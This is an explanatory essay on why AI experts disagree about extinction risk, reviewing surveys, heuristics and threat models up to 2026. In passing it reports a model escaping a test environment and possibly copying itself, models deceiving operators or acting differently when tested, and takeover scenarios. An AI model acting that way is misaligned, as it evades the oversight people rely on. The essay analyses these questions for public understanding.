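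Signers also meant different things by signing. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had second thoughts within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) wrote that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought people should worry about catastrophes, because AI and robots can act directly on the physical world, but he expected to see new dangers coming long before they arrived. He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

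### Testing the diagnosis on 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with concepts such as instrumental convergence. This is roughly what we would expect if ignorance of the arguments explained much of the field's lack of concern. About 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes the 21 percent as everyone who had heard of the idea. Another 63 percent had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more.

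The relationship was weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Many participants also seem to have believed much of the idea without knowing its name, since 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

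In the same survey, 43 percent thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, and 42 percent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so the 78 percent figure does not mean that most of the field was alarmed. If the same people answered each question, at least a fifth of them believed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks were overstated.

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 percent responded. Those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. About 9 percent of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Because they knew the concepts and were worried, this small group would have produced some correlation between familiarity and concern even if familiarity had made no difference to anyone else.

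Even a stronger correlation wouldn't show that teaching the concepts changes minds, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety and pick up the vocabulary by doing so.

Field also ran an experiment within the survey, which is a better test. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random: an explanation of the danger by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly moved, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also read for only five minutes, while Krueger spent hours arguing with some of his colleagues.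 Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that researchers will change their minds once they see the case.

Some of the participants' comments resembled the heuristics on Krueger's list. One complained that the assigned text had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected that its extrapolations reflected the same thinking as the books of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for predicting machine intelligence from trends in computer chips. Although these participants had just read the argument, they may still have judged it by its type, or they may have judged it fairly and found it weak.

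It might help if the right person makes the argument. Participants rated Russell's text the most convincing of the four. Field also cites Vael Gates, who interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022 and found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material written for, and usually by, people like them. But Russell's text changed nobody's mind in this study, even though it was well received.

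In *Diary of a doomer*, Krueger writes that the next big shift after the years of polite indifference was technological rather than cultural. He says large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, finally showed researchers that the problems he had been describing were real. If he is right, many of his colleagues had lacked experience of capable AI at least as much as arguments.

### Turning to the public

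Krueger spent about six months helping to set up the UK government's AI Safety Institute, then left in early 2024. He told Mattila that the job had kept him from speaking publicly, and that he thought the institute's safety tests offered false assurance. In 2025 he founded Evitable (the opposite of "inevitable") to inform and organise the public. The notes for his appearance on the podcast For Humanity describe AI as a crisis of governance and public awareness as well as a technical problem, and say the episode will explain why research alone won't save us.

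Krueger now makes bolder claims than he did in 2019. He and Critch had declined to argue that preventing extinction was an overriding ethical priority, but he titled a January 2026 essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. He told the Canadian Parliament that superintelligence was about five years away if nobody acted, and that governments shouldn't wait for more evidence. In a 2026 blog post, *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, he argues that getting rid of advanced AI chips would clearly be worth it to avoid, for example, a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Krueger welcomed the call but said it didn't go far enough. He wanted an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium" on developing the most powerful AI (Vennavally-Rao,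 2026, *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*).

A small chance of disaster may be enough reason to ask a colleague for an hour's thought, but asking governments to shut down part of an industry requires a better case. Mattila, who distrusts both doomsday scenarios and political overreach, pressed Krueger on this in 2026. Mattila wrote that he had "yet to be shown how that would happen", and that when basic freedoms are at stake, the burden of proof falls on those who want to intervene.

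Krueger puts the burden of proof on the companies. In online comments in 2026, he discussed an AI model that, by his account, had escaped from a sealed-off test environment at OpenAI and gone unnoticed for days. People were arguing over whether the model could have copied itself elsewhere. Krueger wrote that OpenAI should have to demonstrate with very high confidence that the model hadn't done so, however likely anyone thought it was. The choice between Krueger's rule and Mattila's matters most when evidence is thin. If nobody can show either how extinction would happen or that it won't, AI development continues under Mattila's rule and stops under Krueger's.

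When Mattila asked what the path to catastrophe would look like, Krueger admitted that nobody knows, then described a world in which AI is everywhere, directly controls physical systems and can do everything humans do. Mattila suggested robots making robots, and Krueger agreed that this was what to picture. Machines would mine and refine the materials, and design and build more machines, with no human involvement. Mattila asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Krueger compared this to stopping the use of fossil fuels, which is possible in principle but needs everyone to act together while each has a reason to carry on. Businesses that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose out to those that didn't.

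This is a fuller answer than he seems to have had for his three listeners in 2019. But the robots in it already run industry, the government and the security forces, so many of the steps a sceptic would question have happened before the story begins. Krueger explains these steps by competition, and he made some progress on this point. Mattila said that five years earlier he would have doubted that people would willingly let AI make important decisions. He now found the scenario more convincing because he had noticed himself and others handing even personal choices to ChatGPT.

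## How the eight heuristics stand at the end of 2026

Some of Krueger's heuristics relied on facts about AI, or about the people who worry about it, that have changed since 2019. Others concern the kind of claim someone is making, and new facts affect them less.

### Experts and the suspicion of hype

"Outsiders not experts" now has the weakest factual premise of the eight. Bengio had paid the danger little attention, but in May 2023 he began writing and speaking about how advanced AI might go rogue and threaten humanity with extinction. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he thinks it should be a crime to try to build AI that could overpower people and is designed to have its own interests. He also led an international scientific report, published in January 2025, that considers loss of control over AI alongside dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks.

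A more specific warning came in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed with him. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone as ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger thought the risk from current systems was low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*), but he also said that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

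Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Paul Christiano, who helped develop training chatbots on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

The views of a few prominent people don't show what the whole field thinks, and the surveys seem at first to contradict each other. In 2023, half the respondents to an AI Impacts survey gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam sorted most of the answers and reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3 percent named existential risk, while about 11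 percent named malicious use and 7 percent named jobs.

Both results could be right. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity but is nearly certain to fill the next election with fake videos may well name the videos when asked the London question. That question therefore doesn't measure how likely the other 97 percent think extinction is.

Both surveys are also vulnerable to selection bias because few of the people invited responded. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace gives response rates of 15 percent for her survey and 4 percent for the London team's, though she is comparing a rival survey with her own. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, refused to take part in Grace's survey because he thought its questions presupposed the extinction view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.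 If many sceptics did the same, her survey overstates the field's concern.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is striking because their careers depend on AI, but a researcher might want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks and still think extinction very unlikely. Prominent experts also continue to disagree, so anyone who wants to defer to them now has to choose which ones. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, has dismissed the danger for years.

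Many critics now make the opposite objection, distrusting the warnings because they come from insiders. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and that journalists wrongly assume the people making the technology know best. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the latest warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning that a company might end the world also implies that its product is powerful.

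This suspicion is reasonable, but it explains some of the warnings better than others. People who resign are unlikely to be trying to promote their employer. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. A cynic could reply that such tools might protect large companies from new competitors, and that signing did not commit anyone to slowing down.

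Green (2026) offers another answer in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. He writes that 42 mathematicians in the society had warned its president about AI, and argues that they can see the speed of progress for themselves, without relying on the companies. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but was ineligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry.

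Someone who applies the 2019 heuristic would dismiss most of those mathematicians as outsiders to AI. If they also share the newer suspicion of insiders, they would dismiss Hubinger too, and could listen only to the few AI experts with no commercial stake. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, comes close, as do Bengio and, on the more sceptical side, Dietterich.

### Past alarms, concrete threats and science fiction

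"Ludditism has a poor track record" stands about where it did. Ball points out that people have been giving these warnings since at least 2014, and humanity is still here. But most of the warnings were about machines far more capable than any that existed at the time, so our survival so far proves little. More unusually, the alarm now comes from people who build the technology, whereas the Luddites smashed other people's machines. Still, biologists did something similar in 1974, when they called for a pause in some of their own experiments on combining DNA from different species, and decades of such work have not produced the epidemics that some of them feared.

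"No concrete threat model" has lost more of its force. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who ask "But how?" when they hear that AI could kill everyone. Critch was Krueger's co-author in 2020. Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in 2026 and then announced he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety.

They sort every possible case into five categories. In four, the intention to kill belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself, and the fifth covers cases where no person or AI intended to kill. They also give example scenarios of how such deaths could happen.

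In their unintentional scenario, people come to see robots as friends and some countries give them legal rights. Robots then become the main workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels for machines earn more than crops, so farmland disappears, and most of the remaining humans starve. In the scenario about states, countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and one small violation sets off a war that no leader can stop.

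Krueger excluded deliberate misuse from what he meant by AI x-risk, so only some of this counts. In another of the scenarios, a company releases a deadly virus to win a war against governments, which is closer to misuse. The drone war is harder to classify because people chose the policy but lost control of the result.

The categories cover every possibility but don't show how likely each one is. We have to judge that from the stories, and a detailed story can be improbable even when each step is likely. If a story has seven steps and each is 70 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about an 8 percent chance. A sceptic who demands more detail will therefore get a less probable story each time. The relevant probability is the combined chance of all the ways things could go wrong, including those nobody has written down.

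The weakest step in the starvation scenario seems to be the world giving up farming, because a single country that protected its fields could keep its people alive. Critch and Tsimerman would presumably answer that such a country would fall behind economically and lose the power to protect anything. Krueger used the same argument from competition with Mattila, and both accounts depend heavily on it.

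Benthall thinks no one has properly said what the hazard is. He starts from a standard formula in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. The exposure is everyone alive and everyone who might live later. The hazards he finds are engineered viruses and nuclear weapons, which AI only makes easier to create or use. He argues that if a supervirus is possible, someone would eventually make one without AI, so people who fear these hazards should demand better public health and nuclear disarmament.

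He is right that biologists, not AI researchers, must say whether such a virus is feasible. But making it easier to build can greatly increase the risk. Suppose each group able to build it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing it in a given year. With 10,000 such groups, the yearly risk of a release is nearly 10 percent. A delay would also give people time to prepare vaccines.

Benthall recognises that Hinton has a different worry, which is that AI itself might dominate humanity. Hinton says that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken". Here AI is plainly the hazard, so Benthall asks how vulnerable people are. He thinks social scientists should study this, including how easily humans could sabotage the supply of energy and parts that AI systems need. So threat models exist, but nobody has shown how probable their crucial steps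 are.

The heuristic "It's straight out of science fiction" has no bearing on whether the idea of AI x-risk is true, just as it had none in 2019. The Associated Press journalists Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. Shendruk still tells readers to picture Skynet or HAL 9000, and Ball thinks the industry benefits from a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. That tradition may explain why the idea spreads so easily.

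### What researchers can and can't observe

When Krueger listed "It's not empirically testable", there was little to observe. Researchers have since caught models deceiving their operators in tests, or behaving differently when they seemed to recognise a test. Real incidents have also occurred, such as the escape from a test environment that Krueger discussed. These observations bear on part of the case for AI x-risk, since years of testing might have found that capable models never work against their operators. However, the behaviour observed so far falls well short of a takeover, and testers often design situations to provoke bad behaviour.

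Risk can also be low today and serious later, and Hubinger held both views in September 2026. A sceptic can fairly cite his view that today's risk is low, but it applies only to current models.

A clean test result is more reassuring when the test catches a larger share of dangerous models, but a model that recognises a test may behave well until it ends. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If a test catches 95 percent of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces that chance to about 0.6 percent. If the test catches only half of them, the chance is still about 5 percent.

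Nobody can test the final step. Shendruk objects that estimates like Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them, a problem Krueger's 1 percent also had. Waiting won't help much, because if humanity is still here in 2036, Hubinger can say he always thought survival was more likely. Readers should treat his number as an expression of how worried an informed person is rather than as a measurement.

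The same number limits the force of "It's just too extreme". Someone who puts the risk a little above 10 percent still expects everyone to survive the decade, so they can agree that extreme predictions usually fail. The heuristic counts more heavily against confident predictions, such as the title of Nate Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. New evidence about AI hardly changes the heuristic's force, although some predictions about what AI would be able to do also sounded extreme in 2019.

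### Experience of capable machines, and how long is left

Krueger's imagined researcher trained systems that were "dumb as doorknobs" and couldn't believe they would be smarter than him in a few years. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. A year later, Tsimerman left mathematics partly because he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed.

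The researcher also doubted that a machine could outwit someone who controls the hardware it runs on. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, addresses this in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, where she writes that her group's tests show the most advanced AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software.

Exploiting a flaw is much easier than escaping from a company that is trying to stop you. Still, control of a computer depends largely on the security of its software, so owning the hardware is less reassuring than it sounded in 2019.

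Researchers' personal experience with AI, which was a reason to dismiss the risk in 2019, has therefore partly become a reason for worry, and Green appeals to mathematicians' experience in this way. But seeing that AI is capable is different from seeing that it is dangerous, because a researcher who watches a model prove a theorem also watches it do what someone asked. When asked about worries, one respondent to the London survey wrote "Nothing, it's just a software". Years of software doing what it was told are evidence about the systems researchers have used, but weaker evidence about systems that could get away with disobeying.

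"It's too far off" is harder to defend than it was, but experts still disagree about timing. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. A year earlier, about four in ten of the experts in Field's survey thought AGI was too distant to worry about.

Expert panels don't settle the matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average panelist expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers objected. The two differ because an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid.

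Even a fairly slow forecast of fifteen years until dangerous systems arrive gives little reason to wait, because an international agreement or a new field of research could easily take that long. Part of the heuristic was also to wait for more specific problems to appear, and some now have, such as models that deceive their operators in tests. The heuristic is still a fair objection to research on the detailed behaviour of machines that may turn out to be built quite differently.

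### Gowers, Boudry and the next layer of argument

Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, is a good example of an intelligent outsider who avoided the subject before looking into it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he had worried about climate change instead, and knew he had thought much less about AI. Part of him resisted reading more. He wondered how, if he came to believe that AI had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

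None of Krueger's eight heuristics covers this. It is closer to Bengio's admission that he hadn't wanted to look in uncomfortable places.

Gowers describes arguments as coming in layers, with the objections that occur to people first at the bottom, the usual replies above them, and replies to those replies above that. He admits that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer. In January 2025 he spent three hours recording a conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument then was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us, and that it wasn't clear AI had any.

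The next layer comes from Grace's (2022) *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which begins by setting out the standard argument. A machine doesn't need feelings to be goal-directed, just as a chess program doesn't need to enjoy winning. Grace gives several reasons to expect AI systems to pursue goals, including that such systems are likely to be commercially valuable and that training may produce them even when nobody intends it. The rest of her essay, which lists the weaknesses she sees in the argument, belongs to the layer above.

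Gowers finally started reading about AI risk because Tsimerman, whom he knew, was founding an institute for mathematical work on AI safety and asked him to join its advisory panel. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried to be. Later another mathematician, Jessica Wang, gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a conference dinner, and he finished it within a day. This fits Krueger's view that people should listen when someone they respect presents the case to them. Gowers found the book better than he had expected, but he was still "far too uncertain" to try to persuade anyone of a particular position. He hoped only that readers who dismissed the risk for bottom-layer reasons would realise that those reasons already had answers.

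The philosopher Maarten Boudry has gone through those answers and remains unpersuaded. In *What Does AI Want?*, he answers the title's question with "nothing much". He and Simon Friederich had argued in *Philosophical Studies* against the idea that evolution will make AI systems selfish. Wild animals evolved to protect themselves and compete for resources, but people choose which AI systems to keep, much as breeders chose docile dogs. When a group of biologists and AI scholars disputed this in another journal, Boudry wrote a reply. He and Friederich accept that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger, so their reassurance depends on people continuing to control which systems are kept.
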